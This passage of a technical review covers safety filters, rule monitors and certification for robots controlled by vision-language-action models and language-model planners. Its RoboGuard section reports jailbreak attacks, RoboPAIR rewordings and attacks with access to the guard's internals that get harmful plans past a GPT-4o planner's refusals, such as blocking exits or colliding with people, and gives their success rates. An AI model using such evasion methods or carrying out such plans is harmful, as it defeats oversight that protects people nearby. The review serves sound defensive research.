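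These collision rates are lower than most in the table, but they don't show that training works better than filtering. The scenes are different, a run ends at the first violation, and the VLAs in the table had no such training. The low rate also depended on the layout, rising from 2.7% to 6.3% when Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects.

### When an intervention confuses the VLA

A VLA learns from demonstrations, most of which follow similar paths. If a filter lifts the arm over an obstacle, the cameras may show a view that rarely or never appeared in training. The VLA's next command is then less reliable and can take the arm somewhere even less familiar. Hu and colleagues found that after avoiding an obstacle with AEGIS, the arm was sometimes higher than in almost any demonstration and behaved erratically.

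In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a real Franka arm with a filter modelled on AEGIS. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, and compared three sets of training data. Each set contained 200 demonstrations per task, of which 50 were the same in all three. The other 150 followed the usual direct path in one set, varied paths with no obstacle in another, and paths over and around an obstacle in the third.

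The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

| Task and VLA | No filter, usual paths | Filter, usual paths | Filter, varied paths | Filter, avoidance paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

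Without the filter, the arm collided in every run but often finished the task. For example, π0.5 closed the drawer in 45% of runs. With the filter and the usual training data, the collisions stopped, but π0.5 closed the drawer only once in 20 runs. With more varied training data, it could finish the task again.

All three sets were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. Even with 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 safely completed the sponge task in 50–60% of runs after training on varied or avoidance paths, compared with 5% after training on the usual paths. Some of the benefit also carried over between tasks. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations for the sponge and 100 ordinary ones for the drawer, π0.5 safely closed the drawer in 65% of runs.

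Huang and colleagues support the method with a short proof. Let *p*₀ be the distribution of situations in the usual demonstrations, *p*_ν the distribution in the new ones, and *p*_S the distribution the robot meets when the filter is active. If a fraction *β* of the data is new, the training data has the distribution

(1 − *β*)*p*₀ + *βp*_ν

Here *β* is 0.75. If *p*_ν is closer to *p*_S than *p*₀ is, the mixture is also closer to *p*_S than *p*₀ is. But nobody can check this condition when collecting the data, because *p*_S depends on the trained VLA, the filter and the scene. The proof also treats *p*_S as fixed, although retraining the VLA will change it. And a closer match doesn't guarantee more completed tasks. The experiments are therefore the main evidence for the method.

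Training on varied paths could not replace the filter. With the filter off, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. After training on avoidance paths, it avoided collisions in 65% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% with unfamiliar ones.

### Choosing the replacement command

How well the VLA recovers also depends on what the filter does with a rejected command. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) compared four responses in simulation. An arm driven by OpenVLA carried a metal object past a battery with two exposed terminals. The object could cause a short circuit only if it was near both terminals, so the team counted a hazard when it came within 20 mm of each at the same time. They did not simulate the electricity, and the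 filter received exact positions from the simulator.

Without a filter, the arm caused a hazard in 26.9% of runs and completed 44.8% of tasks. With a filter that kept the object at least 10 mm from each terminal, the results over 192 runs were:

| Response to a rejected command | Hazard | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | 4.7% | 14.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 1.6% | 44.3% |
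| Make the smallest correction (barrier method) | 15.6% | 45.3% |
| Try a list of alternatives, mildest first | 35.9% | 51.6% |

An arm that stays in place tends to get stuck, presumably because the VLA's view of the scene barely changes and it outputs the same movement again. The filter intervened in 21.2% of steps when it kept the arm in place, but in only 1.7% when it moved the object away.

The smallest correction keeps the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where it can easily drift into danger. As the braking example suggested, the filter that intervened as little as possible used up its safety margin. The 10 mm rule may exaggerate this problem, because the team counted hazards at up to 20 mm. But under a second rule, which rejected commands only when the object would come within 20 mm of both terminals, a hazard still occurred in 14.1% of runs with the smallest correction,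 compared with 1.6% when the object moved away.

Cao and colleagues also tested the filter with inaccurate measurements. Typical errors of 10 mm in the size of the carried object raised the hazard rate from 1.6% to 12.0%, while typical errors of 20 mm in the positions of the terminals raised it only to 9.4%. If the filter underestimates the object's size, it overestimates the distance to both terminals at once, whereas independent position errors can partly cancel out.

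### Evidence from real robots

The filters by Park and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues have so far run only in simulation. Hu and colleagues present their hardware tests in a video and give no count of the runs. Wilkinson and colleagues show a Franka arm twice moving a banana to a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly get in its way, but they don't report a series of counted trials either. These demonstrations show that the filters can run on real sensors, but they don't measure how often the filters fail.

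Agarwal and Raghunathan compared 16 runs with the filter and 16 without it on a small SO-101 arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 runs with the filter and in 11 without it. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 90. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it. A person moved the hazard by hand, so the two sets of runs were not identical.

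Huang and colleagues report the largest set of counted hardware runs, with no collisions in the 240 filtered runs of their main test. That result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.2%, which is still far below the roughly 30% for AEGIS in simulation. The hardware tests were probably easier for the filter, with one obstacle of a known kind on the path, and an observer might miss a collision that moved an object by only 1 mm.

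### What has been proved

None of these collision rates comes from a proof. Hu and colleagues' theorem covers the gripper and one correctly enclosed obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues' proof covers the whole arm and a held object, but it assumes that the map contains every obstacle, the object doesn't slip in the gripper, and the motors closely follow the commanded speeds. A fast obstacle could also require the arm to dodge faster than it can move.

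Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a certificate, because it relaxes the condition that would prove two ellipsoids are separate. If no command satisfies all the constraints, their filter stops the arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan also treat their filter's reduction in collisions as an empirical result. When their filter finds no acceptable command, it records the problem and lets the VLA's original command through, whereas a Simplex architecture would switch to a verified fallback controller.

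### What an evaluation should report

The share of runs that succeed without a collision is more informative than collision rate or task success alone, particularly alongside the share that stay safe but fail the task. A robot that never moves has no collisions, and one that knocks over a vase may still deliver the cup.

The measured reduction in collisions also depends on how a collision is defined. Across Agarwal and Raghunathan's six hazard conditions, the filter reduced collisions by 58% when any movement of the hazard over 1 mm counted, but by 76% when only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard counted. The remaining collisions were also milder. In the static scenes, the typical collision pushed the obstacle 148 mm without a filter and 33 mm with the wider coverage.

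An evaluation also has to show that the robot would have met the hazard without the filter. In the first battery layout that Cao and colleagues tried, the VLA carried the object well above the terminals and never came within 35 mm of both, so any filter would have scored perfectly. They also found that comparing two rules at the same margin can be misleading. At 5 mm, one rule left a hazard in 31.2% of runs and the other in 8.0%, but both reached 1.6% once each had a suitable margin.

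Silent failures, in which the filter appears to work but protects nothing useful, are harder to find. In 6 of Agarwal and Raghunathan's 624 runs, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name for the hazard, so the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as with the correct name, and only a record of which object the filter guarded revealed the error. A contact sensor can also miss failures. In the battery experiments, two thirds of the hazards occurred without the object touching anything.

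Average timings can also hide late decisions. The attention-guided filter takes 49.3 ms per step on average, and the robot expects a new command every 50 ms. Park and colleagues conclude that the filter keeps up, but with an average so close to the limit, many steps could still be late. Agarwal and Raghunathan give a more useful figure for the barrier calculation, which took no more than 2.2 ms in 99% of steps.

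## Can rules written for agents be enforced on robots?

"Ask before sending money to someone outside the family" and "do not pour water onto a laptop" have the same form: an action, a condition and a response. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, used one rule language for both, and for a self-driving car as well. The rule about liquids has three parts:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to pour.
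- **Check:** the target is not on a list of things that may get wet.
- **Enforcement:** stop.

Suppose a user tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The agent plans five steps: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, and pour. The monitor allows the first four steps but stops the agent before it pours, because the rule allows pouring water only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, and laptops are not listed. Other rules ask the user for permission, make the language model reconsider, or carry out a preset action.

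### One rule language for three machines

The code agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of the programs. Standing in for the user, the researchers judged 58 of those harmless and let them run. In two categories, the rules flagged nothing because the programs didn't contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs.

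The household robot and the car were both simulated. Without rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Wang and colleagues report an overhead of milliseconds.

They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the hazards in the tests. The zero therefore shows that the language can express these rules and that the monitor enforces them, but not that the rules would catch a hazard nobody had listed. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Its monitor blocked all 64 unsafe requests by a language model, which the paper calls "a result defined by the harness and its rules".

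Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. They gave it a tenth of the household hazards as examples and tested the rules on the rest. The abstract gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so the rules would miss 29% of the hazards. However, a table in the paper lists 95.56% as the share of risky tasks that the rules stopped. If the abstract is right, the table overstates that share. For the car, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

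The transfer from code to household tasks was easy partly because the simulated robot resembles a software agent. Its actions are named steps such as "pick" and "pour", and the simulator identifies every object. A vision-language-action model instead outputs small movements that aren't labelled "pour". To enforce the same rule on those movements, a monitor would have to recognise pouring from the angle of the mug and what is below it, in time to turn the mug upright.

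The driving rules deal more directly with physics. One of them applies when a vehicle ahead is less than 10 m away, and sets the distances that the car's motion planner must keep when it follows, yields or overtakes. But the 10 m threshold is fixed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 10 m from 39 km/h, but needs 16 m from 50 km/h. At that higher speed, the rule would apply too late if the vehicle ahead were stationary. The planner would normally have braked by then, so the rule depends on a component it is supposed to supervise.

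### Predicting a violation

A rule about the next action can't detect trouble that builds up slowly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is asked to fetch a parcel while it is cooking. The safety rule is that it must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen doesn't immediately break this rule, but it makes a violation more likely.

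ProbGuard estimates this likelihood from recordings of the agent's past behaviour. It reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination follows another. In the published stove model, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, a probability of 16.8%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one.

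A smaller chain with invented numbers shows how the prediction works. With the stove on, suppose the robot in the kitchen turns it off with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks the rule. If *x* is the probability of an eventual violation from the kitchen and *y* the probability from outside, then

*x* = 0.2*y* and *y* = 0.3 + 0.7*x*

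so *x* is about 0.07 and *y* about 0.35. The chance of staying safe falls from 93% to 65% when the robot walks out. A monitor with a threshold of 80% would intervene at the door, while the robot can still turn back.

In simulated household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% when it responded by prompting the agent again, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without ProbGuard. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. In simulated driving, the longest warning came 15.8 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that produced no false alarms. Each check took less than 50 ms for the household agent and about 100 ms for the car, which is the full cycle of a control loop that runs ten times a second.

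The probability measures how the agent tends to behave, whereas recoverability depends on what the fallback can still do. A car speeding towards a junction may be very likely to break a rule and still have enough room to brake. A dangerous habit may also have caused no violation in any of the recordings, in which case the model would rate it as safe. The estimates apply only to the agent that was recorded, so a team that retrains the agent has to collect new recordings, which a Simplex architecture does not require.

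### Rules that depend on what is in the room

"Do not harm anyone" gives a monitor nothing to test until it knows who is nearby and what the robot can do to them. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, address this with RoboGuard, which works out the specific rules from the robot's own map:

1. A designer writes general rules and describes the robot's functions. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
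2. While the robot moves, it builds a map that lists regions, the objects in them and the paths between them.
3. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons through each rule, and writes conditions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, such as "always" and "eventually". This model never sees the user's request, so a malicious user can't talk it out of a rule.
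4. An ordinary program converts the conditions into a state machine and runs the robot's plan through it.

If the map marks region 2 as a construction site, the safety condition might be □¬goto(region_2), or "never go to region 2". A plan that visits regions 1 and 2 would violate it. Ravichandran and colleagues say the corrected plan follows the proposed one as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns either the whole proposed plan or only the safety conditions.

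Researchers tested RoboGuard on a planner that uses GPT-4o, with harmful requests such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Some requests were direct, and others were generated with RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wordings that get past a model's own refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on simulated maps, with 210 tests for each type of attack.

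| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Inside a misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Reworded by RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Reworded by RoboPAIR with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

The paper's main result, a fall in unsafe plans from 92.3% to under 2.5%, agrees with this table. That result is for a planner under deliberate attack, not in everyday use, and the attacker with access to RoboGuard's internals succeeded about twice as often. The planner completed every safe task with or without the guard.

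On a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, all 35 requests reworded by RoboPAIR succeeded without RoboGuard, and none succeeded with it. With only 35 attempts, the true success rate against RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%. Each RoboGuard check uses one language model query and about 4,300 tokens.

The team proves that the final plan always satisfies the generated conditions. The remaining failures come from conditions that the language model omitted or got wrong, for example when a condition depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. In a separate test on office maps, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the conditions, and 12.8% when it didn't.

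RoboGuard depends just as much on the map. In one test on the Jackal, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard set no conditions and let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a condition that kept the robot away from them. If the mapping software missed a person, RoboGuard would never write that condition for them.

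### Turning a sentence into a condition

Laboratories already have safety rules, but they wrote them for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to convert such rules into a fixed set of fields, from which a compiler builds a monitor. The paper's example is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations". Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach.

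| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination container holds no incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

The sentence does not name hydrochloric acid. A chemist would know from the label or manual page which substance it refers to, and the conversion has to identify that substance too. The compiler then selects a ready-made check for the type of constraint and fills in the substances. It rejects a rule if a field is missing or a substance is not in its register, and the rule is not enforced until a person corrects it.

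Yang and colleagues started with 203 rules and paraphrased them to get 812 examples. The model identified the relevant actions fairly well on rules from sources it had not seen in training (an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100), but the condition it produced matched the correct one exactly in only 23.1% of cases. Some mismatches may be harmless differences in wording. Even so, a laboratory would need someone to check each rule before installing such monitors.

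Improving the translator reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. The abstract reports this fall "after monitor compilation", which sounds like a comparison with an unmonitored robot, but the results table shows that the robot had monitors with both versions of the translator. In the same runs, task success rose from 69.7% to 81.2% and false interventions fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. A simple text-matching program, with no language model, had an unsafe-event rate of 34.2%. All the tests ran in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory that supplies the contents, volume and temperature of every container. A real robot would have to measure these or keep its own record.

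"Keep a safe distance" needs even more work. Someone has to decide whom the robot should keep away from, which points to measure between, how speed counts, how wrong the sensors may be, and what the robot does when it is too close. For a robot at a steady speed *v*, the terms from the earlier calculations give one possible version:

*d* − *e* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *v*ₚ(*τ* + *v*/*a*)

Here *d* is the measured distance between the person and the nearest part of the robot or its load, *e* the largest sensor error, *τ* the reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *v*ₚ the person's walking speed. With *e* = 0.1 m, *τ* = 0.1 s, *a* = 3 m/s² and *v*ₚ = 1.6 m/s, the safe distance is about 0.6 m when the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and 1.6 m when it moves at 1.5 m/s. In AgentSpec's terms, the trigger is a new sensor reading, the check is whether the inequality fails, and the enforcement is braking.

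Even this version would stop a care robot from handing anyone a glass of water. The rule needs an exception for handovers that limits speed and force instead of distance, and a test for when a handover begins. The agent must not be able to declare a handover by itself, for the same reason the evacuation agent must not approve its own requests.

No single person knows enough to write the whole condition. The care home's staff know when residents rest and who may enter a room, the robot's engineers know *a* and *τ*, and the walking speed comes from a safety standard. A language model can draft the condition, but the people who supplied each part should check that the draft means what they intended.

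### What an approved plan leaves open

Checking a language model's plan in ordinary code is worthwhile even when the model's prompt already contains the rules. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulated drone and rover that search for a target under the direction of a language model. Without rules, the model wrongly sent robots out in 53% of cases. Putting the rules in its prompt reduced this to 23%, and enforcing them with a program reduced it to zero. When the researchers corrupted a coordinate in one test, the model without enforcement guessed a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there.

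But a plan such as "go to the kitchen, pick up the kettle, go to the table" contains no speeds or distances, so a plan checker can't distinguish a robot that drives to the table at 0.5 m/s from one that drives at 1.5 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 3 m/s², the robot needs 9 cm to stop at the lower speed and 53 cm at the higher. If someone pulls out a chair 30 cm in front of it, the robot will hit the chair at the higher speed but not at the lower one, even though the approved plan is the same. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety.

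*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) adds supervision while the robot carries out the plan. A governance layer, separate from the agent, holds the rules in a form people can inspect, with different profiles for simulation, real robots and spaces shared with people. Before an action, this layer checks whether the agent may use the required capability and whether the action complies with the rules. During the action, a watcher compares the robot's measurements with the rules. If something goes wrong, a recovery manager interrupts the action and tries to return the robot to an acceptable state, or a person takes over.

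In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during execution, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. Recovery succeeded in 90.7%. The team compared the layer with five alternatives, including an imitation of RoboGuard. The alternatives with governance checks filtered actions equally well before execution, but none detected violations during execution, whereas the layer detected 61.3% of them.

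The zero for the alternatives follows largely from their design, because a system that checks only beforehand can't detect anything later. It is also somewhat unfair to RoboGuard, which on the Jackal kept checking new plans as the map changed. The 61.3% is more informative, because the watcher missed nearly four violations in ten even in simulation. Plan checks and supervision during execution can also share one set of rules. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) accepted 92.8% of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones in a set of 230, then monitored a contract for each accepted task, with some tests on a real robot.

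### Three checks at three times

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this division is unavoidable because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting.

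| Layer | Information it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User (intent) | The request, the policies and the user's role | Rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours |
| Operational (conditions) | Sensor data about the surroundings | Blocks Room 15 during a clinical procedure; limits speed in a dim corridor |
| Functional (motion) | The robot's actual movement | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor; limits the arm's force when it hands over the water |

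An assume-guarantee contract connects the layers. It states that a component delivers a property if its inputs and surroundings meet stated assumptions. The user layer guarantees that the plan contains only authorised rooms, and the operational layer assumes this. The operational layer guarantees conditions and a speed limit that the functional layer assumes. If layers set different limits, the strictest applies. Lower layers also report to higher ones. When furniture blocks the delivery point in Room 18, the functional layer reports it and the user layer can request a new plan.

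**The probability bound.** Suppose each layer keeps its guarantee in 99% of runs. The chance that at least one of them fails can't exceed the sum of the three failure probabilities, 0.03, so

P(safe) ≥ 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

The bound holds however the failures depend on each other. The worst case is that no two failures occur in the same run. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.9703, and if they always coincide, it is 0.99. At the bound, a robot that performs 20 tasks a day would fail at one task about every other day. A 99.9% guarantee overall would require about 99.97% from each layer.

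The second lower bound that Bensalem and colleagues offer is actually an upper bound, because it adds the probabilities that two layers fail together but leaves out the correction for all three failing at once. For their example it gives 0.830, which is higher than the 0.826 from their exact formula. Another exact formula gives 0.857, so the example's inputs are inconsistent. The simple bound, which gives 0.77 for the same example, is correct.

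**Are three layers necessary?** The proof that three layers are necessary starts from three requirements. The check of intent must come before execution and use only information available before the robot observes its surroundings, the check of conditions must use real sensor data, and the check of motion must use the real motion. Any design with fewer stages either breaks a requirement or performs all three checks in fewer components, and Bensalem and colleagues count the second kind as having three layers. A single program that checks the request, then the room and then each movement would therefore confirm the claim, which makes the claim hard to refute. The proof shows at most that checks have to happen at three times, not that engineers must build three separate parts, although separate parts are easier to audit.

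The requirements are open to dispute. "Bring her the pills on the table" may be acceptable or dangerous depending on which pills are there, so the robot has to look before anyone can judge the intent. Conditions and motion are also less separate than the proof implies. The proof requires the verdict on conditions to stay fixed while the robot moves, but the paper's operational layer keeps checking during execution. A monitor that runs ten times a second could test the light level and the stopping distance in the same cycle. A robot that only repeats one approved program may not need its intent checked during operation.

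A weaker claim still holds despite these objections. No check can use information that doesn't exist yet, so a check that approves a plan can't also approve the motion that follows. For a robot that takes open-ended instructions and works near people, three checks are a sensible minimum.

**Admitted problems.** If the same language model works in several layers, one misunderstanding can make them all fail. Such shared failures don't invalidate the 0.97, which already counts a failure of any layer as unsafe. They matter when a designer relies on one layer to catch another's mistakes, because both may fail for the same reason. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the motion check on a physical model that shares nothing with the language model.

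The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Showing at 95% confidence that a layer reaches 99% takes about 300 independent runs without a failure, and showing 99.97% takes about 9,000. Each of an agent's steps depends on what came before, so the usual statistics don't apply directly. The team also has to estimate everything again after each update to the language model.

Passing through the layers in sequence also takes time. Bensalem and colleagues limit their proposal to agents whose planning allows time for the checks, and they leave a full study of the delays to future work. They also note that the bound covers only safety, not task completion.

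### Limiting how much an agent may do

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) proposes a single scheme for software agents and robots. It has five "gears", or levels of permission, which include observing, suggesting, planning and executing. The system decides which gear an agent may use, and certain events trigger a fallback. A second layer of control tracks whether the agent is stable or needs assistance or regulation.

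Gears, which determine how much an agent may do, are compatible with the three layers, which determine what gets checked and when. Bensalem and colleagues' operational layer already sets a level of autonomy, a list of permitted actions and a maximum time before the next checkpoint, and a gear could serve as the level of autonomy.

Ramaswamy and Wang tested the scheme on a cell of three UR5 robot arms in 10,000 simulated episodes, with fault sizes taken from measurements of real arms. It detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline. Because the baseline missed almost everything, the comparison is weak evidence of how the scheme would do against a good monitor. A detected fault can still cause harm, and the proof that the arms never collide holds only under its stated assumptions.

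When a software agent drops to a lower gear, from executing to suggesting, it stops making tool calls, and usually nothing else has to happen. But a robot arm that changes gear in the middle of an action may need one of the approved exits that Gill-Lakhowal recommends, so every lower gear on a robot needs a fallback controller that can carry out such an exit.

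## What must be verified before a robot's monitor can be certified?

An independent body issues a certificate after checking a named safety function against a named standard. The check must cover more than the monitor's program, because a correct decision to brake has no effect if the wire to the brakes is broken. For a robot that must stop before it hits a person, the safety claim depends on at least eight parts.

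| Part | What it has to do | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor logic | Reject every action that leads out of the recoverable set | Proved, if the rule is simple |
| Fallback controller | Keep the robot safe from every recoverable state | Proved for braking; only tested for walking |
| Robot model | Predict the motion to within a stated error | Tested; assumed beyond the tested range |
| Sensors | Detect every person and measure the distance to within a stated error | Tested; assumed in new conditions |
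| Processor | Run the program correctly and on time | Failure rate calculated from component data; timing analysed or only measured |
| Operating system | Start the monitor on schedule and protect its memory | Proved for a few small systems; otherwise tested or assumed |
| Wiring | Carry the stop command | Failure rate calculated; a broken wire should stop the robot |
| Brakes | Deliver the assumed deceleration | Tested at intervals; assumed in between |

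A proof usually covers only the first two rows and takes the others as assumptions.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

In 2024, NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues published a machine-checked version of the Simplex argument in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They used PVS, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. In their model, the monitor tests a switching condition *M* at least once every *τ* seconds. If *M* holds, the learned controller runs until the next test; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

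To prove that a safety property *S* always holds, the engineer chooses a handover condition *G* and proves three statements:

1. At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
2. If the learned controller starts in a safe state where *M* holds and runs for up to *τ* seconds, *S* stays true, and *M* or *G* is true at the end.
3. From any state where *G* holds, *S* stays true however long the fallback runs.

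PVS has checked that these three statements together imply safety, so an engineer only has to prove them for each new machine. The learned controller can be a neural network, because the proof relies only on limits on what the controller can do, such as a maximum speed.

The team applied the rule to three drone problems. In the first, a drone follows another and must stay more than a distance *D* behind it. Suppose both fly at between 5 and 15 m/s, the follower brakes at 5 m/s², and *τ* is 0.5 s. In the worst case, the follower is flying at 15 m/s and the leader at 5 m/s. The gap then shrinks by 5 m before the next test and by another 10 m during braking, so *M* must require a gap of more than *D* + 15 m.

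The formula printed in the paper gives only *D* + 9.4 m. This is probably a misprint, because a drone that used it could end up 5.6 m too close, and PVS should have rejected a proof based on it. The proof covers only the formula in the PVS files, so someone still has to confirm that the flight software uses the same one.

In the second problem, a drone meets another head-on and moves sideways to avoid it. With *D* = 10 m, a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² and the same top speed and *τ*, the sidestep takes 2 s. The drones can close 60 m in that time, so the sidestep must begin while they are at least 70 m apart. They can close another 15 m between two tests, so *M* requires a gap of more than 85 m. In the third problem, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular airspace. When it leaves the inner circle, the fallback turns it round and flies it back to the centre. The ring outside the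 inner circle must be at least as wide as the distance flown in *τ* seconds plus twice the turning radius.

Both designs return control to the learned controller. A separate rule can show only that the fallback restores *M* on at least one possible run. This is weaker than the safety result, which covers all runs.

The models omit wind and sensor error, and the third also omits height. Slagel and colleagues also say that they do not address the many difficulties of deploying run-time assurance in an industrial system. The proof therefore covers the monitor's logic and the fallback for a drone that behaves like the model, but it provides no evidence about the other rows of the table.

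### Failure rates and testing hours

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with whether protective functions work when needed. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a measure to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. When a robot brings someone a cup, stopping before it touches a person is a safety function, but delivering the cup is not.

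The required reliability depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for machine control systems, has five performance levels, from a to e. Performance Level d (PL d), a common requirement for industrial robots, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The upper limit is one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. A failure is dangerous if the function can no longer protect anyone, so a fault that only stops the robot unnecessarily doesn't count.

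Robot-learning papers report much higher rates, though of a different kind. With the whole-arm filter of Wilkinson and colleagues, the simulated arm or its load collided in 8.8% of runs. If each run lasted a minute and the runs were back-to-back, that would be about five collisions an hour, or five million times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is rough because the benchmark puts an obstacle near the arm in every run and PL d limits failures of the protective function, not accidents.

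Testing alone can't realistically close this gap. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶, this chance must be no more than 5% at that rate, so

*T* = ln(20)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours

The test would take about 342 years with one robot, or 3.4 years with 100 robots running continuously. A single failure during the test raises the total to about 4.7 million hours, and the lower limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 30 million hours. Huang and colleagues' 240 collision-free hardware runs would total four hours if each lasted a minute, which would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.75 per hour.

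Engineers instead calculate the rate from component failure data. Suppose one stop channel, from sensor to brake, fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, which is ten times too often. The designer adds a second channel and a self-test that detects a failed channel within an hour and stops the robot. Both channels would then fail independently within the same hour at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example from overheating, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system meets PL d, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

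This calculation covers hardware failures, so it doesn't count the times a neural network misses a person in dark clothes while its hardware works perfectly. The standards control design errors in ordinary software through written requirements, reviews and tests, which are hard to apply to a network that learned its behaviour from data. Running the network on a PL d computer does not make its detections reliable to PL d. Duplicating the network also helps little, because two copies that receive the same image will miss the same person.

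### Standards for the monitor and for AI inside it

A technical report by the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. A robot with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a laser scanner and a simple braking monitor is an example of the second case, and its maker can certify the scanner and monitor by established methods. If the monitor relies on a neural network to find people, part of the safety function is learned, and those methods are no longer enough.

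The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to extend this. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part, which gives guidance, makes the same distinction. Riccardo Mariani, a vice-president at NVIDIA, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that the series covers risk analysis, failure modes, verification and monitoring. The requirements depend on how complex the model is and how the product uses it.

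| Standard | Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the installations that use them | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that have to balance actively | In development; publication planned for about May 2028 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety (information only) | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety | Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026 |
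| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance for aircraft | 2021 edition |

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 explicitly states functional safety requirements that were largely implicit in the previous edition. It also includes the rules on separation distance and contact force discussed earlier. The third part of TS 22440 will contain worked examples. The comment period on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 11 April 2026.

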